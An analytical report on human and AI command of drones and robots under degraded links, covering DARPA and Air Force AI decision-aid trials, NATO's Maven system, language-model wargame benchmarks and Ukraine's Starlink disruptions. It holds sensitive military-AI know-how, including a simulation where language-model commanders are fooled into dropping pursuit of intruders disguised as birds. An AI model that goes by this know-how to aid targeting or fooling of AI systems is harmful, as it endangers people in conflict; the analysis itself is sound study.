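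This commander felt most overloaded when the software that chose vehicles could not be trusted. In shifts that mixed real and simulated vehicles, the software would assign either kind, and people were sometimes working next to the real drones on the ground. The commander therefore had to pick out the simulated ones individually, knowing that a mistake could hurt someone. One person can direct a hundred vehicles only while the software handles the details reliably, because a hundred is far too many to handle one at a time.

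On the last shift, the two commanders ran the swarm together and split the town between them. One found this easier than working alone, but the other found it harder because they had to warn each other about orders that might conflict and work out whose vehicles were causing events near the boundary. Dividing the task, as van Creveld recommended, reduces what each person has to follow, but someone then has to coordinate what happens at the boundary.

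### Poor links or many robots

The trials tested different halves of the problem:

| Trial | Machines under one person | Link | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERBERUS in the Subterranean final | Four walking robots and one wheeled one, plus a drone used briefly | Often absent, with planned periods out of contact | 23 of 40 objects |
| Robinson and colleagues | Three or four ground robots | Helped by relays placed beforehand | 90 of 96 objects with direction, 79 to 81 without |
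| OFFSET in November 2021 | Up to 103 vehicles, some of them simulated | Assumed reliable, but failed on some shifts | Overload in about 3% of estimates |

The best results from each row, taken together, do not show that one person can direct a hundred robots that keep losing contact. The CERBERUS supervisor fell behind with about five machines, and the queue would be much longer if a hundred vehicles came back into range with stored reports. Summaries would shorten it but could hide a robot that needs help. OFFSET's unplanned network failures came closest to testing large numbers and lost contact together, and they produced its longest overload and some of the orders given with the least information.

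### What has changed since 2021

These results come from the machines of 2021. The CERBERUS object detector was a small neural network trained on about 40,000 hand-labelled images, and the team had to tune it to avoid false alarms. Current image models should make fewer mistakes, which would shorten the supervisor's queue. Better planning software might also have detected that a robot past a narrow gap still had somewhere to go. The time a person needs to understand what a robot has done in the last ten minutes has probably changed less.

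Later work has tried to remove the bottleneck through better design. Sriganesh and colleagues built a system with four levels of autonomy, from manual driving to independent exploration, and a screen that shows only the orders a robot can currently carry out. Several robots can follow a lead robot in a convoy, so the operator steers only one vehicle. The system also supports multiple operators. Only one control station can command a robot at a time, and that station can lock out the others.

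The lock prevents conflicting orders, but under the paper's rules, only the station that holds the lock can release it. If that station lost contact with a locked robot, a second operator standing beside the robot could not take control. The lock should expire after a set time without contact, like the permissions in the river crossing example.

A more recent experiment, which Webb and Hunt draw on, deliberately interrupted communications. It had far more participants than the DARPA trials but fewer robots per person.

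### Expert operators and an enemy that does not react

The two operators in Brisbane had each taken part in about 100 runs. Both OFFSET commanders were developers of the system and had been on the project since 2017, and one of them repaired a fault in the display during a shift. The results therefore show what very well-prepared people can do, but not how long a platoon's operator would need to train or how much ordinary operators would vary. With only two people per trial, it is also hard to separate the effect of a method from the habits of the person using it.

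Many people besides the operator kept the robots running. At Fort Campbell, they changed batteries, watched for accidents and carried a device around the launch area to revive drones that the simulated enemy had disabled. In Brisbane, a safety observer followed each robot and could stop it before it damaged itself or hurt anyone. One operator said the observers relieved much of the worry. A soldier whose robots are out of sight would have to watch them more closely or accept more losses.

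DARPA's underground obstacles were demanding and included smoke, trapdoors and falling objects. At Fort Campbell, printed markers represented hostile fighters and bombs, and some could disable a vehicle that came too close. But the markers couldn't follow a drone back to its operator or start jamming at a critical point in a mission, as a real enemy could. They were also easy for cameras to recognise, and Adams and colleagues accept that identifying real objects could cause more errors and more work.

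The underground trials relied on the fact that rock stays in place. A robot that loses its signal behind a corner can usually regain it by going back the way it came. A jammer can move, and may cover the place where the robot expects to report. An enemy who learns that robots turn back when they lose contact can also wait for them there. Relay nodes carry a similar risk because they transmit, and anyone who locates them learns which way the robots went.

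## Trials of AI decision aids in command posts

The supervisors in the DARPA trials fell behind partly because a person had to read every report and decide what to do about it. A headquarters has the same problem on a larger scale, and armed forces hope that decision aids will take over some of the work. The US Air Force has tested such aids in a series of experiments in Las Vegas since 2025, and the US Army and NATO have used another, the Maven Smart System, in exercises.

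### From reports to a plan

Together, these aids do five jobs in sequence: they fuse reports into one picture, identify objects in it, propose courses of action, compare them, and track how the chosen one is going. Maven does several of these jobs for strikes. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how Maven gathers data from many sensors and uses image recognition to highlight possible targets for analysts. The system then passes strike requests up the chain of command and afterwards stores the damage assessment.

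Missing or stale data can cause errors at each step. In the river crossing, for example:

- Fusing reports: one robot sees a truck at 13:50 and another sees the same truck at 13:56. At 20 kilometres an hour it has moved 2 kilometres in between, so software that ignores the times will show two trucks.
- Identifying objects: a weak link carries only small, compressed images, and conditions may differ from those in the training data. Soldiers using Maven noticed that an algorithm got worse when the weather changed.
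- Proposing courses of action: if nobody has reported that the bridge is down, every plan may cross it.
- Comparing them: a plan may score badly because it relies on 2nd Platoon, which the map shows a kilometre away. If the platoon has since moved closer, that plan may be the best one.
- Tracking execution: a platoon that cannot report trouble looks the same as a platoon that has none.

An error at an early step can make the results of later steps wrong, even if those steps work perfectly. Data can also go missing inside a headquarters that has good communication links. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reports that tools in one trial sometimes failed to recognise a message, and that developers struggled to combine data from different sources.

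### The Air Force's first two trials

The Air Force calls its trials Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each one, software developers spend two weeks with battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an air battle. The developers write tools for a particular kind of decision and revise them as the battle managers try them in simulated fights.

In the first trial, in April 2025, US and Canadian staff worked through a combat scenario in the usual way, then through a similar one with AI. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that, in the Air Force's initial analysis, the staff made decisions seven times faster with AI, dealt with twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions. The colonel in charge said that machine errors were "on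 par with human error." Since the run with AI came second, some of the improvement could have come from practice. The Air Force could have separated the two effects by having half the staff use AI in the first scenario and the other half in the second.

DASH 2, in July 2025, had a narrower task, choosing the best available weapon system for an already identified target. Six company teams and one military team built tools, and the Air Force again compared battle managers working with and without the software. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the machines produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated thirty times more options than human-only teams, with accuracy "on par with human performance." Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

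Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind the trials, gave reporters a more cautious account. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he says that an algorithm produced ten options in roughly eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes. But some of the ten were not viable. He gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) describes the errors as subtle ones, which are harder to catch than blatant ones and take more expertise to correct.

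The two accounts are compatible, because people also produce plans that don't work. But if people and software have the same error rate, a set of ten plans will contain, on average, more than three times as many bad ones as a set of three.

The option counts are harder to reconcile. More than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems is over 300 per problem, but General Claude spoke of ten, and thirty times a crew's three options would be 90. The figures probably measure different things, and neither account defines an option. For example, plans that differ only in which of two identical aircraft flies a route might be counted separately.

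### Where the claim that AI beat the planners comes from

DASH 3, in September 2025, produced the strongest claim of the series. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official release of 5 January 2026, reports that 97% of the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard. The headline of Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) refers to these figures.

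The participants came from the United States, Canada and Britain. They had to solve problems such as finding new bases for aircraft whose airfield was damaged, or protecting a disabled navy ship. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution:

- The problems covered land, sea, space and cyberspace, while most participants had trained for air operations. One had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare.
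- The crews normally work with classified networks and real performance data, and here they had unclassified approximations.
- They had about 20 pages of documents to absorb beforehand, and often forgot or misremembered them under pressure.
- The company with the best tool had cleaned up the briefing data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form its software could use.
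- Producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out, and none of the tools was ready for operational use.

The release also compares the best tool with people in general, which favours the software. If seven tools were each right 80% of the time and each were scored on 30 options, the best score would be about 90% by luck alone. Luck can't explain a gap as large as 97% against 48%, but a fair comparison would use the best crew's score or the average tool's, and the release gives neither. It also does not identify the judges or state whether they knew which plans came from people.

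Some of the crews' difficulties were realistic, since staff in war also face unfamiliar problems with too little time, and software that retains all 20 pages would help them. The use of cleaned data is a bigger problem for a commander with poor communications links, because the best result in the series came from the tool whose developers had done the most to tidy its inputs. Nobody will have time to do that for reports that arrive late and out of order.

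### Chained tools in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined several tools in a larger trial called MASH, the "multi-decision" version of DASH. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, describes three tools used in sequence. The first recommended actions a force could take against a target, the second ranked the capabilities that could carry them out, and the third added the support each capability would need. Different companies wrote the three tools, and software from the Air Force's research laboratory passed data between them.

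Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a week earlier the team had taken 50 minutes to an hour to complete a single tasking, and that with the software they finished five or six. By then the team had also had a week's practice. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said the first trends resembled the earlier results but analysis was still under way.

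Chaining tools makes their accuracy more important. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and none corrects another's mistakes, the final plan is right only about 73% of the time. A person who checks the output between steps could improve on this but would slow the process.

A Space Force officer led the crew in another DASH in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the scenario and that software measured each run with and without the companies' tools, but it does not give the measurements. Ohlund said the trials were moving towards ambiguous problems that have "no perfect answer." Such problems are closer to what commanders face, but they will make it harder to determine what share of plans is valid.

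### What the speed figures measure

The series has produced very different estimates of how much time AI saves:

| Trial | What the figure compares | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2 | Options produced per second | 3 in 16 minutes | 10 in 8 seconds | 400 |
| DASH 2 | Time to produce a set of options | 16 minutes | 8 seconds | 120 |
| DASH 3 | Time to produce a course of action | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | More than 19 |
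| DASH 2 | Speed of recommendations, according to Ohlund | Not given | Not given | 16 |
| DASH 1 | Speed of the staff's decisions | Not given | Not given | 7 |
| MASH | Taskings finished in about an hour | 1 | 5 or 6 | 5–6 |

Breaking Defense calculated the largest ratio from General Claude's figures. The smallest comes from one officer's recollection, but it is probably the most useful to a commander because it covers finished work, including the part people do. The trials used different tasks and tools, so the table can't show exactly how much time people add. The ratios are still consistent with software cutting one stage of a job to seconds and leaving the others unchanged.

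Checking is one of those other stages. Suppose a battle manager needs a minute to check each option. Checking all ten options from DASH 2 takes ten minutes, which makes the process only about 1.6 times faster than the 16 minutes people took alone. If 70% of the options are good and the battle manager stops at the first good one, the process takes about a minute and a half on average, roughly ten times faster than people alone. Checking three hundred options would take five hours, so a reliable ranking is much more useful than a long list.

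Generating more options does not necessarily raise the chance that at least one will work. If each option has an independent 70% chance of working, three options give a 97% chance that at least one works, so increasing the number to ten adds little. The options may also share a flaw. If the software did not account for the weather, for example, all ten may fail together. In the worst case, the options always succeed or fail as a group, and ten give the same 70% chance as one.

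People also have to recognise the good option. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that the tools suggested space and naval options that would not otherwise have come to mind, but that the sergeant lacked the training to use those systems fully. Software can help most with such unfamiliar options, but a battle manager is also least able to spot errors in them. Kahn and colleagues estimate that even cadets doing a task they had practised followed wrong advice from an AI in roughly one case in twelve.

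Fast planning also helps less when links are poor. With good links, a report might be a minute old when planning starts. Cutting planning from 16 minutes to a few seconds then means the order is based on information about one minute old instead of 17. With poor links, the report might already be 20 minutes old and the order might take ten minutes to deliver. The same cut means the information is about 30 minutes old when the order arrives instead of 46, but the order is out of date either way.

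Speed still matters. Even a good plan is useless if it arrives after the enemy has left, and a staff that can replan in a minute has time to start again when a late report gets through.

### Whether the faults can be engineered out

The developers attribute the bad plans in DASH 2 to the tools being only two weeks old. General Claude said that this left no time to build in all the checks, that later versions would take factors such as weather into account, and that a real system would get a longer development period. According to the official account, one change to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

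If software fails because it lacks information about clouds and infrared sensors, developers can add that information. In MASH, the courses of action improved noticeably between the first and second week. When weather degraded the Maven algorithm's performance, soldiers told the developers and worked with them to improve it.

DASH 3 still did not properly simulate weather. The organisers introduced its effects by hand, a method called white carding, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund said they had not overlooked weather and would build it into later models.

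An omission can be fixed only after someone notices it, and subtle errors are easy to miss. Even a perfect rule about clouds needs a current weather report. If the latest report is six hours old and describes a clear sky, a tool with the rule will recommend the same infrared weapon as a tool without it. In a discussion of data problems near the front line, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* quotes Michele Edmondson, a general in charge of Air Force communications, as saying that the service struggles with data integrity.

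Developers could also address part of this by having the tool mark every option that depends on an old report. A battle manager would then see that the infrared plan assumes the sky is as it was six hours earlier. In the same article, Major General Luke Cropsey, who manages the Air Force's command and control programmes, suggests limiting AI to uses where people have a good idea of what the answer should look like. That would make errors easier to catch, but it would exclude many of the unfamiliar problems on which the tools did best in DASH 3.

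### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven is that it let a targeting cell of about 20 people match the performance of one with more than 2,000 staff. The claim comes from Probasco's study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which compares the corps's cell with the one used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many consider the Iraq cell the most efficient in US military history. The corps developed its version of Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which build up from simple simulations to units firing live ammunition at practice targets.

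Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The team studied how the Army managed the project and deliberately left out most details of the system, so the study gives no figures for targets, times or errors and does not define "performance". Many of the interviewees had helped build the system.

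The two staff numbers may not count the same kind of people. Twenty is the size of a cell, while 2,000 seems to include the people who supported one. The newer cell also depends on others, including satellite operators and at least 21 companies that contributed software. The corps was aiming at practice targets, while the staff in Iraq faced a real enemy and had to consider real civilians. The comparison is good evidence that software removed a lot of manual work, such as copying data between systems and passing requests along, but it can't show that 20 people would make equally good decisions in a war.

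Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make a thousand high-quality decisions an hour, choosing some targets and dismissing others. If a cell of 20 people made all these decisions, each would get 72 seconds of one person's time, or 36 seconds each from two people. That may be enough to confirm a clear image of a tank, but it leaves little time to ask why a report is missing.

### What NATO declared

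NATO bought its own version of Maven and announced in 2026 that the system had reached "full technical operational capability." The Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), published on 12 August, dates the milestone to 22 June. Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, dates the original press release to 30 June.

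The declaration means that NATO's communications agency confirmed that the system met all the requirements of the alliance's operational command. The announcement doesn't list those requirements. A separate board approved the system for use on NATO's classified network. These decisions help show whether the software is finished and secure, but they do not measure whether headquarters make better decisions with it.

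Before the declaration, NATO tested the system in the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026. The tests included automating the exercise's script and the opposing force's responses, which helps the people who run an exercise more than the commanders taking part in it. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) reports that headquarters also used Maven in exercises to improve situational awareness and decision-making, with some 550 people using it at the Joint Warfare Centre in Norway. SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* puts the total number of users at more than 10,000. These figures show how widely NATO has adopted the system, but they don't measure how it performs under jamming.

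SIGNAL Media describes a tagging feature that could help with stale data. If a country labels an image "not for targeting," NATO staff can attach a tag that keeps the image out of the targeting process. They could presumably also use tags to exclude old data, for example by removing a vehicle's position from the process ten minutes after the last sighting.

### No reported run with the links cut

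The published accounts of DASH, MASH and Maven in exercises describe no run in which the organisers cut, delayed or falsified the data reaching the staff. The closest case was the change to the rules of engagement in July 2026, because a tool that missed the change would have produced plans based on the old rules. In MASH, the developers sat directly behind the people using their tools.

The organisers could add a proper test without much difficulty. They already use white cards for weather, and could use them to announce that no position reports will arrive for the next twenty minutes. Better still, they could stop the reports unannounced and see who notices. Crews would work with and without the aid, and with good and bad links, in varying order. Outside judges who did not know which crews had used AI would then score the decisions the crews actually made. A commander would learn more about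 degraded information from even a few such runs than from another increase in the number of options.

In a fictional scene, Army researchers McDowell and colleagues describe an officer whose communications are jammed earlier than expected. The officer's software uses its own sensors to propose new plans, and estimates which plans the software in other units is probably proposing. Units can then choose the same plan without communicating.

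This would be a machine version of common ground, but copies of the same program can give different answers when jamming leaves them with different data. The scene allows for this, since one battalion far to the west probably doesn't have the better plan on its list, and another officer has to get a short message through to it.

### Language models with missing and false reports

Researchers have degraded the inputs in tests of language models working without a human staff. Earlier studies mostly tested whether a model could plan at all. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks (2024) had a language model draft courses of action from military doctrine and mission details. The model produced first drafts within seconds and revised them after comments from the commander. Goecks tested it against a human expert and other algorithms in a military version of the computer game StarCraft II.

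Planning also has to continue after the fighting starts. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) found that simulation could support decisions during a ground battle, in some cases by showing the commander the best plan found so far while the search continued. It left open whether the software could reuse partial results when the situation changed, which would save time whenever a late report came in.

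In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 136 anonymised scenarios from real conflicts since 1945. They removed 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the sentences in each scenario, or replaced the same shares of the data with conflicting reports. The models received a score from 0 to 1 for their choice of targets, use of resources, timing and protection of their own force.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 with full information, 0.82 with 20% of the information missing, 0.74 with 40% missing and 0.52 with 60% missing. Removing the first 20% lowered the score by only 0.02, probably because the rest of the text made up for it, while going from 40% to 60% missing lowered it by 0.22. A staff that had seen the model perform well with small gaps could easily expect too much of it when the gaps grew. Contradictory reports did more harm than missing ones.

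Four features of the test limit what it can show:

- Language models did the scoring, using checklists from military law experts, and all three of the judges were also among the nine models tested.
- No human staff worked through the scenarios, so people might have done better or worse with the same gaps.
- Removing sentences at random is unlike jamming, which tends to remove the newest reports or everything from one area.
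- None of the four scoring categories is about recognising that there is too little information to decide, which is often the most important thing for an aid to tell a commander.

WARBENCH also tested small models on a gaming laptop. These results may matter more for a force with poor links, because a headquarters that uses a large model over the internet loses access to it when the connection fails. The small models scored between 0.17 and 0.22 with complete information, less than half of what Claude Opus 4.6 scored with 60% of it missing. They took nearly half a minute per decision on average. Compressing them to run on weaker hardware made them faster but worse.

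The models date from early 2026 or before, and small models have been improving quickly. A headquarters could also carry a more powerful computer than a laptop. But an army that tests its aid with the large model and then uses the small one in the field will learn little from the test about how the aid performs there.

Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026), in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, tested whether one model should command the rest when messages fail. In a simple simulation, four defenders protected an area for 40 seconds against two or four intruders, and language models chose the actions on both sides. Over 900 rounds, the experiment compared three arrangements: a single model commanding all the defenders, a separate model for each defender with the work divided through an auction, and defenders acting independently.

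In the rounds without false reports, intruders got through 32% of the time against the central commander, 29% against independent defenders and 15% against the auction team. Poor communications explain only part of the commander's disadvantage, because the published figures imply that intruders got past it about 25% of the time even when every message arrived.

Losing individual messages at random changed no team's results by more than 2 percentage points. Losing the same average share in bursts raised the commander's failure rate by 10 points, and a short radio range raised it by 18, although the 18-point figure is very uncertain. The auction team's failure rate changed by at most 5 points in any condition. The ELICIT agents also coped well with random losses, but the burst result supports the suspicion that real jamming is worse than random loss at the same rate.

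In another condition, one defender sent false positions, which raised the commander's failure rate by 12 percentage points. A stronger model in the commander's role let intruders through less often than the cheaper model, by 12 points with perfect communications and by 30 points with false reports. Model quality may therefore matter most when the information is bad. But even the stronger model dropped intruders from pursuit in about 60% of decisions when they looked like bird-shaped drones. A one-sentence warning in its instructions reduced this to between 0% and 25%, though someone has to know about the trick beforehand to write the warning.

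The simulation had no human commander, and it paused while the models generated their outputs, typically for two seconds. A real drone flying at 30 metres a second would cover 60 metres in that time.

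## How forces in Ukraine command uncrewed systems under jamming

In Ukraine, two armies direct large numbers of drones while each tries to break the other's communication links. No trial or exercise puts commanders under that kind of pressure. But nobody controls the conditions as they would in a trial, and most accounts come from soldiers, officials, bloggers and drone makers who have a stake in how events are described.

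### Two links and a shared picture

A drone crew usually depends on two links, one between the pilot and the drone and one between the crew and its headquarters and neighbouring units. If the first fails, the crew usually loses the drone. If only the second fails, the crew can still fly and strike, but headquarters can't see what it is doing. A ground robot that loses its link can stop and wait, while a drone in the air keeps moving.

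The typical strike crew that CSIS describes includes a commander who decides whether to engage, so the crew could in principle make that decision without headquarters. In practice, this depends on rules that both armies keep largely secret, including who may approve a strike when a higher commander cannot be reached.

Ukraine is also short of people. Its forces face roughly three times as many Russians, according to The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, and one Ukrainian drone specialist told The Washington Times (2025) that there are sometimes more drones than operators. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a front line that machines increasingly hold. In September 2026, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said drones accounted for over 95% of strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). The CSIS figure is lower, at roughly 80% of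 strike missions, but the two may not count the same things.

Ukrainian forces share information about the battle largely through Delta, a cloud-based system. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reports that Delta combines information from drones, satellites, fixed cameras, other sensors and reconnaissance units. All branches of the armed forces use it, at every level of command. Drone operators plan missions in an application called Mission Control, which also helps them avoid friendly fire. Another application, Vezha, lets many people watch the same video, uses AI to pick out possible targets and passes them to strike units.

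All of this needs a connection, and little is public about what Delta's users see when their connection is poor. Whether the map marks old reports as old, for example, would matter a great deal. A crew that can't reach Mission Control presumably also loses one way of knowing which nearby drones are friendly.

The clearest public warning came from Oleksandr Dmitriev, founder of OCHI, a separate system that gathers video from thousands of drone crews. After Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, failed in July 2025, he warned against relying on cloud services to command units and relay reconnaissance, according to The Standard's *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications*. His warning is more convincing because he had little obvious reason to publicize such a weakness.

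Russia has no working equivalent of Delta. Kolomychenko (2026) writes in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* that a system meant to link headquarters, scouts, artillery and aircraft is still not fully functional after decades of development. Many Russian units instead use groups on Telegram, a civilian messaging app, to send coordinates, share drone video and warn each other of air attacks. These groups are quick to set up, but each unit sees only what the members of its own groups post.

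### Four losses of satellite service

Starlink resists jamming fairly well, and both armies came to depend on it. Its failures are the closest thing to natural experiments in this war, because each cut or restricted a link at a known time.

| Start | Who lost service | What happened | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2025 | Both armies | Starlink's core software failed | About two and a half hours |
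| September 2025 | Both armies | Starlink failed worldwide again | 34 minutes until service began to return |
| 1 February 2026 | Russia | SpaceX blocked unregistered terminals | Indefinitely |
| 14 October 2026 | Ukraine | Fast-moving drones lost their connection | Ten days, then again from November |

SpaceX said a failure of internal software services caused the July outage, which was unrelated to the fighting (Protz, 2025, *Starlink back online overnight*). Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that crews carried out missions without a video feed and used strike drones for reconnaissance. The missing feed was probably the one to headquarters, since a pilot can hardly steer a strike drone without any picture, so headquarters would have seen much less than usual. Another drone commander told reporters that their unit had postponed operations, according to Polskie Radio.

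This is the cleanest of the four cases because its timing was accidental, but it can't show how much an army loses in battle when its links fail. Russian units lost the service too. A Ukrainian drone pilot interviewed that summer by CEPA, another Washington think tank, said most Russian units used Starlink. The Insider's *Starlink outage along front lines disrupts Ukrainian military operations* used Brovdi's posts to time the second outage, which was so short that units could wait for it to end.

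The Starlink cut-off of February 2026 affected only Russian forces. Russian units had obtained terminals through middlemen, and at Kyiv's request SpaceX disabled every terminal in Ukraine that was not registered through Delta or a civilian government portal. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia finds alternative to Starlink* cites a signals officer in a Ukrainian brigade who said that Russian forces halted some movements for a while because they could not explain to their units what to do next. The Insider reports that Russian bloggers described command posts "sitting without feeds" and control that had fallen back to its 2022 level.

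The Starlink shutdown hurt Russian forces most near the front. Analysts quoted in *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia's War Effort?* (Kitachayev, 2026) say that headquarters could switch to cables and fixed satellite dishes, but infantry and drone teams on the move could not. Infantry no longer knew what was happening to their left or right. According to RFE/RL, drones still flew under radio control or with onboard guidance, but less accurately and more slowly.

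Accounts differ on how badly the Starlink crackdown hurt Russian forces. Within days, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry called it a "catastrophe" for the Russians, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian brigades detail Starlink crackdown*. A Russian servicewoman told President Putin on television that communications were excellent. Kolomychenko, who had less at stake than either, expected "inconvenience and inefficiency, but not the collapse of command systems." The bloggers' complaints deserve some weight because the bloggers were contradicting their own side's official line, although several also had a quarrel with the military leadership.

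Ukraine retook 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February, according to Euromaidan Press' *Almost all Russian coordination relied on illicit Starlink* (2026). In the last two weeks of the month it gained more ground than it lost, for the first time since 2023. It would be a mistake to credit all of this to the lost links:

- Ukraine had asked for the cut-off, so it could prepare attacks to exploit it.
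- Russia's own censor began slowing Telegram on 10 February, though it later agreed to delay this in the war zone.
- DeepState, a Ukrainian mapping project, marked the recovered land as a grey zone, not as liberated.

Russian units soon had some form of communication again, but a real replacement for Starlink took much longer. A Ukrainian drone commander guessed it would take about six months (Euromaidan Press, *SpaceX's Starlink block is already disrupting Russia's elite drone unit*), which was about right for a partial replacement. Ukrainian military intelligence told Janes (2026) that Russia's new Rassvet satellites could provide service over Ukraine for "several hours" by the end of July. In November the same agency said Russia was already using them for military communications (Flynn, 2026, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*).

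A satellite link may be useful even if it is available for only a few hours a day. Analysts cited in bne IntelliNews' *Russia's Starlink rival Rassvet is operational over Ukraine* think that predictable windows could be enough to support coordinated drone attacks. Commanders who know when the link will be available can schedule the decisions that need it.

### When the supplier limits the link

On 14 October 2026, Ukrainian drones using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began to lose their connection above about 160 kilometres an hour. The Ukrainians had received no warning. One corps reported that the connection sometimes dropped for 10 to 20 seconds at only 110 to 120 kilometres an hour while the drones kept moving, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026). At those speeds, a drone travels 300 to 670 metres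 before its pilot regains control. The corps cancelled some missions.

Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that for the first few days the Starlink speed limit varied between units and types of drone, from 72 to 161 kilometres an hour. A crew whose video froze could hardly tell whether the cause was the speed limit, a fault or the enemy. The drones' suppliers were also unsure, and one did not rule out a software glitch. The cause of the restrictions is still in dispute. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) cites Western media reports that the Trump administration was behind them, while RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX explains Starshield speed restrictions imposed on Ukraine* reports that SpaceX blamed technical issues.

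The 161 km/h speed limit on Ukraine's Starshield links lasted ten days and then returned in November (Zoria, 2026, *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links*). President Zelensky at first said it affected the entire front line (Reuters, 2026, *Zelenskiy says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine's defences*). A senior member of the military said that by 27 November it applied only over Russian-occupied territory (Myronyshena, 2026, *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*). Another military source said that some strike missions were losing extremely high numbers of drones and that commanders had cancelled others.

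Andrii Biletskyi, who commands a Ukrainian army corps, gave a much milder account in October, saying that the changes had affected military operations only briefly. Both accounts could be true, because his corps was fighting on the ground, while the November complaints came from people familiar with strikes far behind the front. A speed limit doesn't affect a terminal in a trench or a command post, so commanders could still talk to their units when they could no longer steer a fast drone. Watling's distinction between control and command would predict that control fails before command.

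Interceptor drones had a worse problem. Zelensky said that they lost contact with their operators above 100 miles an hour, a speed too low to catch Russia's jet-powered attack drones, and he blamed the limit for Russian hits on electrical substations. But Russia was also on course to launch twelve times as many of these drones in November as in August, according to *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026). Hits on substations would probably have increased even if the interceptors had never lost contact.

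Brovdi had called for more varied communications after the first outage in July 2025. Some units listened, and a drone battalion told Militarnyi in October 2026 that the situation was complex but under control because it had other systems. But Ukraine's overall dependence on Starlink seems to have grown. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) describes how satellite links allowed Ukrainian drones, from spring 2026, to hit moving vehicles dozens or even hundreds of kilometres behind the front. Commanders apparently kept using the link despite two short outages because it worked well the rest of the time.

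### What each response gives up

Both armies have responded to broken links mainly by adding backup links, running cables to drones, making drones partly autonomous, and letting people lower in the chain of command make decisions.

Backup links change command the least, because headquarters can keep directing units as before. They require people and equipment close to the enemy. The pilot who spoke to CEPA described Russian chains that began with a modem and continued through relay stations a couple of kilometres apart. If a chain has five relays and each works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chain works only 77% of the time. Relays also need antennas in high places, and Ukrainian drone operators have reportedly attacked the people putting them up.

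Watling recommends three separate networks, one to show neighbouring units where everyone is, one to direct fire, and one to carry orders and reports. Starlink did part of each job for both armies, so a single fault could interrupt all three. Separate networks would fail at the same time less often, but an army has to buy, power and maintain each one.

Some drones are controlled through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them, so there is no radio signal to jam. By September 2026 they made up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*. The pilot has video until the end of the flight and can still call off an attack, so cable preserves more human judgement than any of the other responses. But the drone can't fly further than its cable, which can also snag or break. The Modern War Institute describes treetops littered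 with old fibre. Cable doesn't reduce the number of pilots needed either, and the crew's link to headquarters remains as vulnerable as before.

Onboard autonomy is mostly "last-mile targeting." While the video still works, the pilot selects an object on the screen, and the drone keeps heading for it after the link fails. A person has chosen the target, much as the Pentagon's original directive required for semi-autonomous weapons that lose contact. But once the link drops, nobody can call off the attack. A drone flying at 20 metres a second that loses contact 500 metres from its target flies on for 25 seconds, even if a civilian appears. The drone may also lose track of its target. In footage from January 2024, a Russian drone locked on to an armoured vehicle but turned aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

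Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company sells modules that lock drones onto targets, told The Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20% to 80% in preliminary results. The meaning of that figure depends on which drones it counts. If 100 drones take off, 60 get close enough to lock on and 48 hit, the hit rate is 80% of those that locked on but 48% of those that took off. In May 2025 another Ukrainian manufacturer said that crews struggled to get small drones close enough.

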